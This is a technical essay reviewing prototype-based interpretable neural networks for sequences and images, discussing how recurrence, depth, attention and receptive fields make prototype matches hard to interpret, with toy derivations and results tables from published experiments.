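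The number of examples can also be a problem. On DBPedia, a collection of short encyclopedia texts, softmax spread the weight so widely that 90% of it covered 190 examples in a typical prediction. Sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero, reduced this to four, while accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.7%. Reducing the number further, to one or two, sometimes produced worse examples, which shared features that helped classification but meant little to people.

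ProtoAttend must store a database of candidates, which can be as large as the training set. Arık and Pfister used smaller ones, with 4,096 texts for DBPedia and 32,768 pictures for several image collections. The keys and values can be computed in advance, so predictions remain fast, but training on one image collection took 4.45 times as long as usual. A greater drawback is that experts no longer have a few dozen prototypes to read and correct. The weights are also no easier to explain than distances. When the model classified texts as being about athletes, the chosen examples had similar sentence structure, words and concepts, and readers can't tell from the weights which of these mattered.

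### Shortening the example

A projected review may contain words that have little to do with its role as a prototype. Ming and Qu therefore let a prototype be projected onto part of a training sequence. They search for the subsequence whose embedding is closest to the prototype. A subsequence is what remains after deleting any number of elements and keeping the rest in order. A 20-word review has about a million of these, and each additional word doubles the number.

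They use beam search, which follows only a few promising candidates at a time:

1. Find the three training sequences whose embeddings are closest to the prototype.
2. Delete one element from each of them, in every possible way, and compute the embedding of each shortened version.
3. Keep the three versions closest to the prototype and repeat step 2 with them.
4. Stop when nothing is left to delete or no deletion brings an improvement, and replace the prototype with the embedding of the best sequence found so far.

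The search tries at most 630 shortened versions of a 20-word review. For a protein of 512 amino acids, the longest the model accepts, the limit is almost 400,000 for each prototype. Ming and Qu say the computation grows with w·T²·N, where w is the number of candidates kept, T the sequence length and N the size of the training set. This estimate looks too high, since only the first step of their algorithm uses the whole training set.

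Shortening reduced the average Yelp prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words and the average protein prototype from 274.5 to 130.7 amino acids, with no significant change in accuracy. A string of 131 letters is still a lot to compare by eye. The formula as printed doesn't reward shorter sequences, so the search drops an element only if it finds a closer match without it. Ming and Qu did not shorten the heartbeat prototypes.

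A shortened prototype is no longer a real example. One prototype comes from a review that complains of slow service, greasy noodles and bland sushi and ends by saying the customer probably won't ever go back. The shortened version keeps the words "slow service greasy bland ever go back". The search removed the negation, so the last three words suggest the opposite of what the customer meant. The encoder apparently places both versions near the same strongly negative prototype. This is useful to know about the encoder, but a reader who sees only the shortened text could easily be confused.

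### Letting people edit the prototypes

Once every prototype has a readable example, people can change the model by changing the examples. Ming and Qu allow users to create a prototype, revise it or delete it. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on the same data. During fine-tuning, the user's sequences stay fixed, and the software recomputes each prototype after every update of the encoder:

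pᵢ = r(seqᵢ).

Projection is unnecessary here because the prototype always equals the embedding of its sequence. In ordinary training, the two can diverge for four epochs.

To test the idea, Ming and Qu asked online workers which of three prototypes expressed the sentiment most similar to a given review's. One was the model's closest prototype and the other two were random. Excluding questions where most people chose "none of the above", the model's choice matched the most popular answer 61.8% of the time. Ming and Qu then looked at the prototypes that had lost the vote, deleted five whose neighbouring reviews had mixed sentiments, and replaced or revised 13 others. In a second round, agreement rose to 68.2%, and the model's accuracy on the test data hardly changed.

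With 70 questions per round, the improvement amounts to only about four more answers in agreement. Individual workers also agreed with the majority more often in the second round (69.8%, compared with 66.7% in the first), so the new questions may have been easier.

Xie and colleagues tried editing the prototypes in PahNet. Ten volunteers from their laboratory with some training in ECGs looked for heartbeats that were typical of the data but unlike the existing prototypes. Medical experts then approved the best candidates, nine of which appear in the paper. PahNet's accuracy on the three rhythm classes rose from 81.0% to 84.1% after the model was trained further. ProSeNet and the model of Hong and colleagues improved by similar amounts. The experiment lacks a comparison with randomly chosen heartbeats, so the gains could come from more prototypes or more training rather than from the experts'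 knowledge.

Editing also gives experts control over only part of the comparison. A cardiologist can add a prototype heartbeat that lacks a P wave, the small bump before the main spike, because its absence is a sign of atrial fibrillation. But the cardiologist can't specify that the missing P wave should be the feature that counts. The encoder still determines which other heartbeats are close to the new prototype.

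## Why recurrence and depth hide what a match is based on

Two papers trace this problem to recursion in sequence networks. Zhang and colleagues write that "highly recursive functions" usually leave a "non-negligible disparity" between a prototype explanation and the original input. Ni and colleagues had used the phrase "highly recursive functions" two years earlier, but about deep sequence models in general. Neither paper defines or measures the disparity. Zhang and colleagues do measure how much a prediction changes when they remove the top prototypes, but a prototype can strongly affect the output even if its relation to the input is obscure.

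A recursive function takes its own earlier output as an input. Sequence networks do this in two ways. A recurrent encoder applies the same function at every time step, so a heartbeat of 187 readings passes through 187 nested applications of it:

h₁₈₇ = g(x₁₈₇, g(x₁₈₆, … g(x₁, h₀) …)).

A network can also stack layers, each of which processes the output of the layer below. When Ni and colleagues reran ProSeNet, they used two recurrent layers for reviews and proteins but only one for heartbeats, where a single layer worked better than a deeper stack. All the depth in their heartbeat model therefore comes from processing the sequence step by step. Its longest chain of operations, from the first reading to the final embedding, has 187 steps, compared with 51 for a two-layer model reading a 50-word review.

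### Different inputs, same embedding

A toy encoder shows the effect of time steps alone. Its state is a single number that starts at zero, and at each step it halves the old state and adds the new reading:

h(t) = 0.5h(t−1) + x(t).

| Input | h(1) | h(2) | h(3) | h(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three inputs end at 1, so the distance between any two of them is zero, and ProSeNet's formula gives every pair a similarity of 1. Although one trace has a tall spike at the start and another has a small bump at the end, the model cannot separate them, because everything after the encoder uses only the final state.

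The same encoder can give a lower similarity to inputs that are closer together. The sequences (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 3) are 2 apart, both as raw inputs and as embeddings, so their similarity is 0.02. The sequences (8, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) are about 8.1 apart as raw inputs, but their similarity is 1.

Writing out the recursion gives

h(4) = 0.125x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₃ + x₄,

and any change to the input that leaves this sum the same has no effect on the embedding. Real encoders have larger states, but they still compress. Ni and colleagues gave ProSeNet 50 units per layer. If a linear encoder turned 187 readings into 50 numbers, there would be at least 137 independent directions in which someone could alter the heartbeat without moving its embedding. A nonlinear encoder doesn't escape this, because no continuous function can map 187 free numbers to 50 without sending some different inputs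 to the same point. Real heartbeats are not 187 free numbers, though. Neighbouring readings are closely related, so exact collisions between real beats may be rare.

The decay factor determines how much weight the first reading of a heartbeat keeps after the 186 steps that follow it. With a factor of 0.9, it keeps about three billionths of its original weight, compared with 15% for 0.99 and 83% for 0.999. *Prototype Transformer* (2026), which describes a language model whose "prototypes" are memory slots with decaying averages, reports the half-life of each slot as −ln 2/ln β, where β is the decay factor. By this formula, the half-life in the toy encoder is one step, and a factor of 0.99 gives 69 steps, or a little over half a second of heartbeat. An LSTM or GRU has no single half-life, because its gates recompute the decay at every step from the current reading and state.

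This could affect how well a recurrent model handles heartbeats. Ni and colleagues observe that normal and atrial premature beats have similar overall waveforms but differ at the start. An encoder that reads from left to right has to retain that difference through the rest of the beat, and possibly through a run of zeros, because Kachuee and colleagues padded shorter beats to give every row 187 readings.

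### Small differences can grow

If the toy encoder doubles its old state instead of halving it, the rule becomes

h(t) = 2h(t−1) + x(t).

The input (1, 0, 0, 0) now ends at 8, and (1.1, 0, 0, 0) ends at 8.8, so their similarity is exp(−0.8²) ≈ 0.53. The inputs differ by only 0.1 in one reading, and applying the same formula to them directly would give 0.99. Adding the 0.1 to the last reading instead would move the embedding from 8 to 8.1 and give a similarity of 0.99, so the position of a change matters more here than its size.

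In a real encoder, the multiplier at each step is a matrix called a Jacobian, which gives the effect of a small change in each input entry on each output entry. By the chain rule, the effect of reading k on the final state is a product of these matrices:

∂h_T/∂x_k = J_T J_{T−1} … J_{k+1} B_k,

where J_t is the effect of the previous state on the state at step t, and B_k is the effect of reading k on the state at step k. In the toy encoders, every J is 0.5 or 2 and B is 1. In a trained network, each J stretches some directions and shrinks others, and it changes with the input. The same small bump might therefore move the embedding of one heartbeat a long way and barely affect another.

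Even a plain average of four readings has collisions, so they don't require recursion. But for an average, or for the toy encoder, one line of algebra describes every input that ends at a given point. Nobody can write out a similarly useful description for 187 nonlinear steps whose multipliers depend on the input. A person can still compute the similarity score exactly, but has no practical way to say in general which heartbeats would receive it.

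The doubling example is exaggerated, because each entry of an LSTM's output lies between −1 and 1 and differences can't double forever. But they can still grow large enough to bring ProSeNet's similarity close to zero. Two embeddings with 50 entries can be up to 14 apart, and the similarity is already down to 0.02 at a distance of 2.

A developer can also limit the growth. An encoder φ has a Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs,

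‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

When layers are stacked, the constants multiply, so ten layers with a constant of 1.5 could stretch a difference by a factor of up to 58. For a recurrent encoder, suppose each step multiplies a difference between states by at most a, and a difference between readings by at most b. If both inputs start from the same state, then

‖h_T − h′_T‖ ≤ b Σₖ aᵀ⁻ᵏ ‖x_k − x′_k‖.

For the doubling encoder, L is √(8² + 4² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 9.2, so two inputs 0.1 apart must have a similarity of at least 0.43. The pair above has a similarity of 0.53, which is above that minimum.

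This guarantee starts from similar inputs and concludes that their embeddings are similar. A reader of a prototype explanation has to reason in the opposite direction: the embeddings are close, so the sequences should be alike. No upper bound supports that step. An encoder that outputs zero for every heartbeat has L = 0, the lowest possible constant, and gives every pair a similarity of 1. The reader would need a lower bound,

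‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≥ m‖x − x′‖, with m greater than zero.

A similarity of s would then guarantee that the two sequences lie within √(−ln s)/m of each other. But m can be positive only if the encoder never maps two different sequences to the same point, which is impossible for an encoder that compresses 187 free readings into 50 numbers.

### A single vector has no positions

In the halving encoder, a final state of 1 could come from the first, third or fourth reading, and the state doesn't record which. The last hidden state in Ming and colleagues' ProSeNet has more entries, but they don't correspond to positions in the sequence, so it has the same limitation.

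ProSeNet computes one distance between two whole reviews and never compares individual phrases. As Ni and colleagues put it, the model can't locate the relevant areas of the input. This is easy to overlook in the pizza example, where the closer prototype is "good food but worst service", because a reader will naturally pair "worst service" with "service is extremely slow" and "good food" with "pizza is good".

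Ordinary convolutional classifiers also lose location, even without recurrence. They compute a vector for each segment and then keep only the largest value of each entry across all positions. Suppose one segment has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and another, much later, has (0.2, 0.8). The pooled vector is (0.9, 0.8), which combines values from two places and occurs nowhere in the sequence. It would match a prototype at (0.9, 0.8) perfectly, although each segment alone would score only 0.61.

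Could a developer recover the location afterwards? One option is to compute how sensitive the similarity score a is to each reading:

∂a/∂x_k = −2a(e − p)ᵀ ∂e/∂x_k.

This fails for the best matches. When the embedding e coincides with the prototype p, the difference e − p is zero, so the sensitivity is zero for every reading and the importance map is blank. Deleting words one at a time and re-encoding the review works even for perfect matches, but the effects of single deletions needn't add up. For example, deleting "extremely" might matter only while "slow" is still there. Both methods also explain the match post hoc, so they bring back the doubts about faithfulness that a built-in explanation is supposed to remove.

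### Similarity that mostly reflects the label

Training also encourages the encoder to remove differences between inputs with the same label, regardless of sequence length. The classification error depends only on the labels, so it does not increase when the encoder removes a difference between two negative reviews. Removing that difference also lowers the clustering term, because the reviews can then move closer to a shared prototype.

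In the extreme case, the encoder sends every negative review to one point and every positive review to another point far away. If each point has a prototype with a weight of 4 for its own class, the model gives the correct class a probability of about 0.98. The clustering, evidence and diversity terms are all zero, so none of them penalizes this solution. For any negative review, the explanation would be another negative review with a similarity of 1, and the two might have nothing in common except the label.

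A complete collapse raises the loss more when there are more prototypes. With 20 per class, the diversity term pushes the prototypes apart, and the evidence term requires at least one training review near each. But the remaining reviews can still cluster around a few prototypes, and nothing in the loss requires the reviews near one prototype to share a topic. In Ni and colleagues' rerun of ProSeNet, a review that praises a restaurant's food and service has a similarity of 0.96 to one about a family's day out at an arcade.

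Some models strengthen the label's influence on matches. In *ProtoTSNet*, a clustering term draws part of each time series towards a prototype of its own class, and a separation term pushes all parts away from prototypes of other classes. The paper reports how often the most similar prototype belongs to the true class. On recordings of hand movements with 15 classes, the median was about 90%, although for one class it was only 8%. A high percentage shows that matches agree with the labels, but not that the matched parts resemble their prototypes, since a fully collapsed encoder would score 100%.

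Song and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that label training discards detail. They trained two prototype models on the same large collection of ECGs, one with 20 diagnostic labels and one without any. They froze both encoders and tested them on other tasks, scoring them by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test data | Trained with labels | Trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
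| Heart conditions in children | 0.696 | 0.776 |
| Structural heart disease | 0.763 | 0.810 |
| PTB-XL diagnoses | 0.836 | 0.881 |
| CODE-15% diagnoses and mortality | 0.948 | 0.949 |

The two models were almost equal on CODE-15%, whose seven labels overlap with the original 20. The label-trained model did worse on the children's conditions and on structural heart disease, where the labels were new, as one would expect if its encoder had dropped information that the 20 labels did not require. PTB-XL fits this pattern less well because its labels also overlap with the original ones, but it has 71 labels, and the encoder may have lost some of the finer distinctions between them.

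Song and colleagues found a more dramatic result in audio. They trained an encoder on 527 categories of sound, froze it and used it to identify 1,251 speakers. The frozen encoder was right 0.3% of the time, compared with 42.6% after further training on the speakers. Its original training required it to recognise speech but not to tell one voice from another.

Song and colleagues suggest that label training also explains why the medical students preferred prototypes from the model that learned without labels. Their comparison can't establish this, because the preferred model also learned from the larger collection, while the other trained only on PTB-XL. The students did not rate the label-trained model that used the larger collection, and those ratings would have helped separate the effect of labels from the effect of more data.

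Even without labels, training affects which inputs get similar prototype scores. For ECGs, this model learned to give similar scores to different recordings from the same patient. A strong match may therefore reflect anything that tends to stay constant across one person's recordings, whether or not it matters for the diagnosis.

### How much signal lies behind a convolutional match

Convolutional encoders keep a separate vector for each position, which seems to solve the problem of location. But each vector depends on a stretch of the input called its receptive field, and the receptive field grows with every layer. With filters w readings wide, a unit in the first layer depends on w readings. Each further layer adds w − 1, so after l layers the receptive field is

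l(w − 1) + 1.

Ni and colleagues, who give this formula, used filters 30 and 50 readings wide on heartbeats.

| Layers | Filters 30 wide | Filters 50 wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 88 | 148 |
| 4 | 117 | 197 |
| 6 | 175 | 295 |
| 7 | 204 | 344 |

At 125 readings per second, one layer of the narrower filters covers about a quarter of a second. Seven layers cover 204 readings, more than the 187 in a stored beat. A unit in the middle can then depend on the entire heartbeat, so highlighting "the segment that matched" no longer excludes any part of the beat as the basis for the match. Ni and colleagues used a single layer in their own model.

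The formula applies when the filter moves one reading at a time. With larger steps, the receptive field grows much faster, because one step in a deep layer corresponds to many readings in the input. Five layers of filters 5 readings wide cover 21 readings when the filters move one step at a time, and 125 when they move two. A sixth layer increases the 125 to 253. *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes* (2023) gives formulas for the left and right ends of the receptive field that account for step size and padding, so that a developer can highlight the correct stretch.

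Song and colleagues point out that ProtoECGNet, like ProtoPNet, maps a match back to a region of the input without accounting for the true receptive field. They warn that this could make the prototypes misleading and limit how deep an encoder such models can use. Their own model cuts each ten-second ECG into 19 overlapping one-second windows and encodes each window separately, so nothing outside a window can influence its match score. They acknowledge, however, that one second may be too short to capture a rhythm that extends over several beats.

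The formula gives the theoretical receptive field, which contains every reading that could affect a unit, but those readings don't all matter equally. With two layers of filters 3 wide, a unit depends on five readings. There is one path to the unit from each of the outermost readings, two from each of their neighbours and three from the centre reading. With more layers, these path counts approach a bell curve. *On Optimizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks by Evolutionary Computing* (2018) summarises research that found the same bell shape in image networks and calls the influential central region the effective receptive field.

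For heartbeats, the effective field could be much smaller than the theoretical one. If the network were linear and all the weights in its seven layers of 30-wide filters were equal, about 95% of the total weight would fall on the central 90 of the 204 readings in the theoretical field. Real weights are unequal and change during training. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the effective field of some deep networks starts small and grows during training.

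The effective field can also depend on the content of the input. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) measured it in a network that smooths photographs, by sending the gradient of a single output point back to the input. The field was always small for a point on a strong edge, but elsewhere it grew as the smoothing became stronger. If heartbeat encoders behave similarly, the effective field around the tall central spike could differ from that on a flat stretch, and a developer would have to measure it separately for each match.

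The theoretical field supports a guarantee that no reading outside it can affect the match, but in a deep network it may cover the whole input. The effective field is narrower and probably closer to what a reader wants to know, but an unusually large value outside it, near the margin of the theoretical field, could still change the score.

The timing of features also becomes less precise with depth. *MSTAR* (2024), a study of network designs for time series, compares the features at successive stages of a network applied to ECGs. The features look much like the signal where the receptive field is a single reading. In later layers they become more abstract, and the sharp stripes that mark the timing of events become blurred.

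### Self-attention mixes every position at once

In a transformer built for classification, a single layer of self-attention lets each position's output depend on the whole sequence. Suppose two positions hold the values 3 and −1, and the layer averages them with equal weights, so both become 1. Two positions that hold 2 and 0 also become 1, so a match at the first position could come from an original 3 or an original 2.

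Zhang and colleagues make a related criticism of attention. The network computes attention weights from pairs of elements, then multiplies them by vectors from every position. They conclude that the result can't be tied directly to a small set of raw elements.

Adding layers multiplies the routes that information can take from one position to another. In the eight-word pizza review, information from "but" can reach the position of "good" directly in one layer. With two layers, it can go through any of the eight positions on the way, and with twelve layers there are 8¹¹, or about 8.6 billion, routes. Most of these may carry very little information. Transformers also add each position's old vector to the new one, which helps keep the vector at "good" largely about "good".

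Self-attention removes one difficulty of recurrence, because each layer connects the first word to the last in a single step, however long the review is. Early words therefore don't lose influence merely because they come early, and the product of Jacobians has one factor per layer instead of one per time step. But the vector at every position can depend on the whole input from the first layer onwards.

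### Discarding detail is part of the job

A model builder could reply that most of this loss of detail is intended. Comparing encodings that preserved every detail would be no better than comparing the raw sequences. If two reviews make the same complaint in different words, the user wants them to match on meaning, so the distance between the raw inputs is the wrong standard.

Depth can also produce more meaningful units. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026) examines a four-layer network that processes sequences with several levels of structure. Units in the first layer respond only to single letters, while deeper units respond to whole "sentences" and "paragraphs". A match between two of the deeper units would leave out the individual letters, which could make it more useful. But the researchers could identify what the units respond to because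 they had built the levels into the task and simplified the network so that a linear analysis applied. In data such as restaurant reviews and heartbeats, the levels are not specified in advance.

Two inputs can be close in the latent space without being close in the input space. The similarity score doesn't show which details the encoder discarded, so a reader can't judge a particular match from the score alone. A similarity of 0.95 between two heartbeats could mean that the encoder ignored a small shift in timing, which a cardiologist would welcome, or that it ignored a missing P wave, which the cardiologist might consider the most important fact about the beat.

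A shallow encoder may not solve the problem either. A single layer with filters 30 readings wide can't measure the interval between two waves that are half a second apart. The final layer would have to combine separate matches, and it loses the interval if it uses only the best score for each prototype.

### Whether deeper encoders give worse explanations

No published experiment appears to vary the depth of a sequence encoder and measure the quality of its prototype explanations. Ni and colleagues compared ProSeNet models of different depths on heartbeat data, but only to choose the one that performed better. *ProtoTSNet* varied how the encoder groups the input channels and whether it was pretrained, but not its depth.

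The closest experiment uses photographs. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) note that most models in the ProtoPNet family draw a box around a small part of the picture, even though the matching unit depends on the whole picture. They built prototype models on standard image networks cut off at different layers and trained them to recognise 200 bird species.

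One test of an explanation starts from random noise and restores the pixels of a bird photograph in the order of importance given by the model's heat map. The result is the share of pixels restored before the original similarity score returns. Two other measures are consistency, the share of prototypes that keep matching the same part of the bird, and stability, how often the matched part stays the same after noise is added to the picture.

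| Network and cut | Mean receptive field | Pixels needed | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, earlier | 9.7% | 13.0% | 75.3% | 66.9 | 45.0 |
| VGG13, later | 33.5% | 29.5% | 78.1% | 67.0 | 42.5 |
| VGG16, earlier | 15.7% | 7.0% | 76.4% | 62.0 | 46.4 |
| VGG16, later | 52.5% | 32.0% | 79.8% | 69.5 | 51.6 |
| VGG19, earlier | 22.8% | 21.4% | 77.1% | 60.1 | 42.5 |
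| VGG19, later | 70.4% | 43.4% | 80.1% | 47.6 | 64.2 |

In all three networks, the later cut improved accuracy by about three points and required more pixels to recover the match, partly because its receptive field is wider. Consistency and stability showed no clear trend. With VGG16, both were better at the later cut, while with VGG19, consistency fell and stability rose. The consistency test uses a 72-by-72-pixel region for every network, so it does not fully reflect the wider receptive fields.

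Receptive field size alone doesn't determine how many pixels a network needs. Two other networks in the same experiment both had a mean receptive field of about 70%, but one needed 13.0% of the pixels and the other needed 72.8%.

Cutting a network at a later layer changes both its depth and its receptive field, so these results can't separate the effects of the two. A developer working with heartbeats could hold the receptive field constant by comparing one layer with filters 88 readings wide to three layers with filters 30 wide, since both cover 88 readings. If cardiologists found the three-layer model's matches harder to understand, a larger receptive field could not be the reason.

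## Signs of the gap in trained models

Trained sequence models show some of the problems that recurrence and depth should cause. The evidence is thin, though, and most of it comes from researchers comparing ProSeNet with their own models.

### Long prototypes and an odd match

When Ni and colleagues ran ProSeNet's beam search on ECG data, the shortened prototypes kept an average of 78.40% of the original signal on MIT-BIH and 87.42% on PTB. In a row of 187 readings, 78.40% is about 147 readings, or 1.2 seconds. The search mostly trimmed the edges, so a cardiologist would still have to compare one nearly complete heartbeat with another.

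One would expect this if the final state mixes information from the whole beat. The encoder had only one recurrent layer, so stacked layers can't be the reason. But the search itself may be responsible, because its formula doesn't reward shorter sequences. Ming and Qu's protein prototypes shrank to 48% of their length, although the proteins were longer than the heartbeats and took more recurrent steps to read. Showing that recurrence is the cause would require running the same search on an encoder without it.

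Ni and colleagues also show ProSeNet's explanation for a review that begins "absolutely fantastic ! great customer service and delicious food". The model had two recurrent layers and correctly predicted "positive" from these prototypes, among others:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing tacos with handmade tortillas | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| A family's day out at an arcade | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
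| "good variety . large bowl . protein regular bowl", then unagi (eel), pineapple and mango | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The third prototype doesn't mention service, and its only clear praise is "good variety", but it contributes almost as much as the taco prototype. This suggests that the encoder has placed many positive reviews close together regardless of topic, which supports the argument about labels more than the one about depth. It is also a single example, which Ni and colleagues chose to show a competing model's weaknesses.

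### Short and long reviews

A single vector should represent a short review better than a long one in which the opinion changes several times. Hong and colleagues tested this by dividing six collections of reviews into shorter and longer reviews at 25 words, the limit that Ming and Qu had used. They compared ProSeNet with their own model, ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence to a prototype separately. This version of ProtoryNet used a ready-made sentence encoder without further training.

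| Reviews | Share that are short | ProSeNet, short | ProSeNet, long | ProtoryNet, short | ProtoryNet, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 0.2% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| Amazon | 6.0% | 90.8% | 87.3% | 84.3% | 89.3% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 94.3% | 93.1% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 65.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% | 75.1% | 80.9% |
| Hotels | 2.1% | 100% | 92.8% | 100% | 94.9% |
| Steam games | 23.8% | 79.1% | 84.8% | 86.0% | 88.1% |

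ProtoryNet was more accurate on long reviews in every collection except Rotten Tomatoes. On short reviews, ProSeNet was more accurate in three collections, tied in two and less accurate on Steam.

Hong and colleagues see this as an advantage of matching sentences. However, ProSeNet lost only 1.2 points on long Yelp reviews, while ProtoryNet gained 8.6. The Amazon and Rotten Tomatoes results show the same pattern. In these three collections, the ranking depends more on ProtoryNet's weakness on short reviews than on ProSeNet's weakness on long ones. The two models also use different encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching sentences.

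All of these figures measure accuracy. A model can classify a long review correctly and still explain the classification with a prototype that has little in common with the review, as in the unagi example.

### Moving a match with invisible noise

Researchers have tested prototype explanations much more thoroughly in image models than in sequence models. ProtoPNet compares its prototypes with a grid of vectors computed from the image, much as segment-based models compare theirs with a row of vectors computed from the sequence.

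In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that prototype explanations work only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tried to create pairs that only the network would rate as similar, and pairs that only a person would.

First, they looked for patches that the network scores as similar but a person would not. They took a bird photograph that ProtoPNet classified correctly and chose a prototype that the network had found in a sensible place, such as the head. Then they adjusted the pixels in 40 small steps to lower the prototype's similarity there and raise it somewhere else. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. In one example, the network still named the right species, but it now found the head prototype on the bird's stomach, with a higher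 similarity than it had originally found on the head.

To measure how often this works, they tried to move each of the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 photographs, and counted a photograph as a success if at least one prototype moved. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with an 18-layer encoder and 93.0% with a 34-layer one. The success rate for a single prototype could be lower.

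Adversarial training, which adds deliberately disturbed pictures to the training data, reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for the smaller encoder and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the larger one.

These results support the claim that an encoder can turn a tiny difference in the input into a large one in the latent space. The deeper encoder was slightly harder to fool, so the results don't show that more layers make the problem worse. With only one trained network of each size, that difference may not mean much.

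### Compression as a hidden clue

Hoffmann and colleagues also needed pictures that look alike to a person but not to the network, so they saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. The compression left traces that a person would hardly see.

Accuracy for three different encoders was 80–82% on test pictures compressed in the same way, but only 45–50% on the original test pictures. The pictures differed for only half of the species, so accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. In the examples shown, similarity to the top prototype also dropped sharply, and the top-ranked prototypes often changed. A person looking at the explanation for a compressed picture would see two similar birds and could not tell that compression had contributed to the match.

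Compressing training pictures at random reduced the problem, because the compression traces no longer predicted the species. After this training, the model with the 34-layer encoder was 76.6% accurate on the partly compressed test set and 77.7% accurate on the original pictures. The similarity scores became steadier, although some differences remained.

Depth may not have contributed to this. The traces helped predict the label, so even a shallow encoder would tend to pick them up during training.

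### Changing the picture outside the box

If the box that ProtoPNet draws around a match contains everything that mattered, changes outside the box should not affect the similarity score. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tested this by searching for changes outside the box that lower the strongest prototype's score as much as possible.

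| Model and encoder | Fall in similarity | Box overlap lost | Rivals overtaking | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG16 | 7.0% | 17.9% | 1.2 | 71.0% | 64.9% |
| TesNet, ResNet-34 | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34, repaired | 1.7% | 8.5% | 1.6 | 76.5% | 74.0% |

"Rivals overtaking" is the average increase in the number of prototypes from other species that score higher than the original one.

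Sacha and colleagues suggest that VGG16 does better than ResNet-34 because its receptive field is narrower. This explanation would fit the argument about stacked layers, but the two networks differ in many other ways.

TesNet is a relative of ProtoPNet that projects the picture's vectors onto the prototypes instead of measuring the distances between them. With the same ResNet-34 encoder, its similarity fell by only 3.4%. Removing TesNet's special training terms didn't eliminate the advantage, so Sacha and colleagues attribute it mainly to the similarity function.

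Part of the advantage may come from how the fall is measured. ProtoPNet's score is log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where d is the distance and ε is a tiny constant. The formula is steep near zero, so the score drops by a quarter when d rises from 0.1 to 0.2. However, fewer rivals also overtook TesNet's prototypes, and rankings depend less on the scale of the scores.

The repaired version combines two changes to training. In the first, the network processes each picture twice, once complete and once with everything outside the highlighted area blacked out. A penalty,

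L = ‖s − s̄‖₂,

then pushes the two similarity maps, s and s̄, closer together. This adds about 40% to the training time. The second change covers random rectangles in half of the training pictures with grey or noise. On its own, it reduced the fall in similarity to 5.0% and raised accuracy on unmodified pictures to 78.6%.

### A box in the wrong place

Some of the misalignment comes from how the software draws the box. The usual method stretches the small grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and outlines the highest values. It assumes that each position in the grid corresponds to the same position in the photograph, whatever the network's architecture.

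Carmichael and colleagues wrote an algorithm that computes exactly which pixels can affect each unit. Among the earlier models they reviewed, a VGG19 encoder had the smallest receptive fields, which still covered about 70% of the image on average.

They then compared the usual heat maps with maps based on exact receptive fields, using the same trained networks for both. Their test restores a photograph's pixels in order of importance. A VGG19 network cut at an earlier layer needed 99.9% of the pixels with the usual map and 21.4% with the new one, while VGG16 needed 35.5% and 7.0%. Since the encoder's depth was the same in each pair, the difference came only from how the maps were drawn.

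An exact map can't narrow a wide receptive field, so Carmichael and colleagues also cut their encoders at earlier layers, which lowered accuracy somewhat. Their accuracy is harder to compare with that of rival models, because the rivals' reported accuracy may be too high. The original ProtoPNet code uses test accuracy to guide training, and the published code of the later image models that Carmichael's group examined doesn't set aside separate validation data either.

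### Does the number of layers matter?

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) allows a comparison of encoders that differ in depth but not in receptive field. It introduced the consistency score that Carmichael and colleagues later used, which requires a prototype to match the same part in at least 80% of its species' test pictures. Huang, Xue and colleagues applied the score to ProtoPNet, four of its relatives and their own model. The number in each encoder's name is its number of layers, and according to Carmichael and colleagues, all four encoders in this table have a mean receptive field of 100%.

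| Model | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 16.4 | 21.5 | 18.8 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 28.3 | 24.9 | 21.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 35.7 | 48.5 | 40.6 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 44.2 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 48.6 | 63.1 | 62.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | 70.6 | 62.1 | 68.1 | 72.0 |

The deeper ResNet gave more consistent prototypes in four of the six models, while the deeper DenseNet gave less consistent ones in five of six. If depth has an effect of its own, it is too small or too irregular to show here. The deeper encoders also compute more features at each position, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth. The consistency score depends on the usual method of drawing boxes, so it may partly measure misplaced boxes.

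Huang and colleagues obtained much larger differences without changing the encoder. With ResNet-34, consistency rose from 15.1 to 52.9 when they changed ProtoPNet's similarity function, added a penalty for similar prototypes and adjusted other settings. It rose to 67.5 when they let each prototype count only towards its own species.

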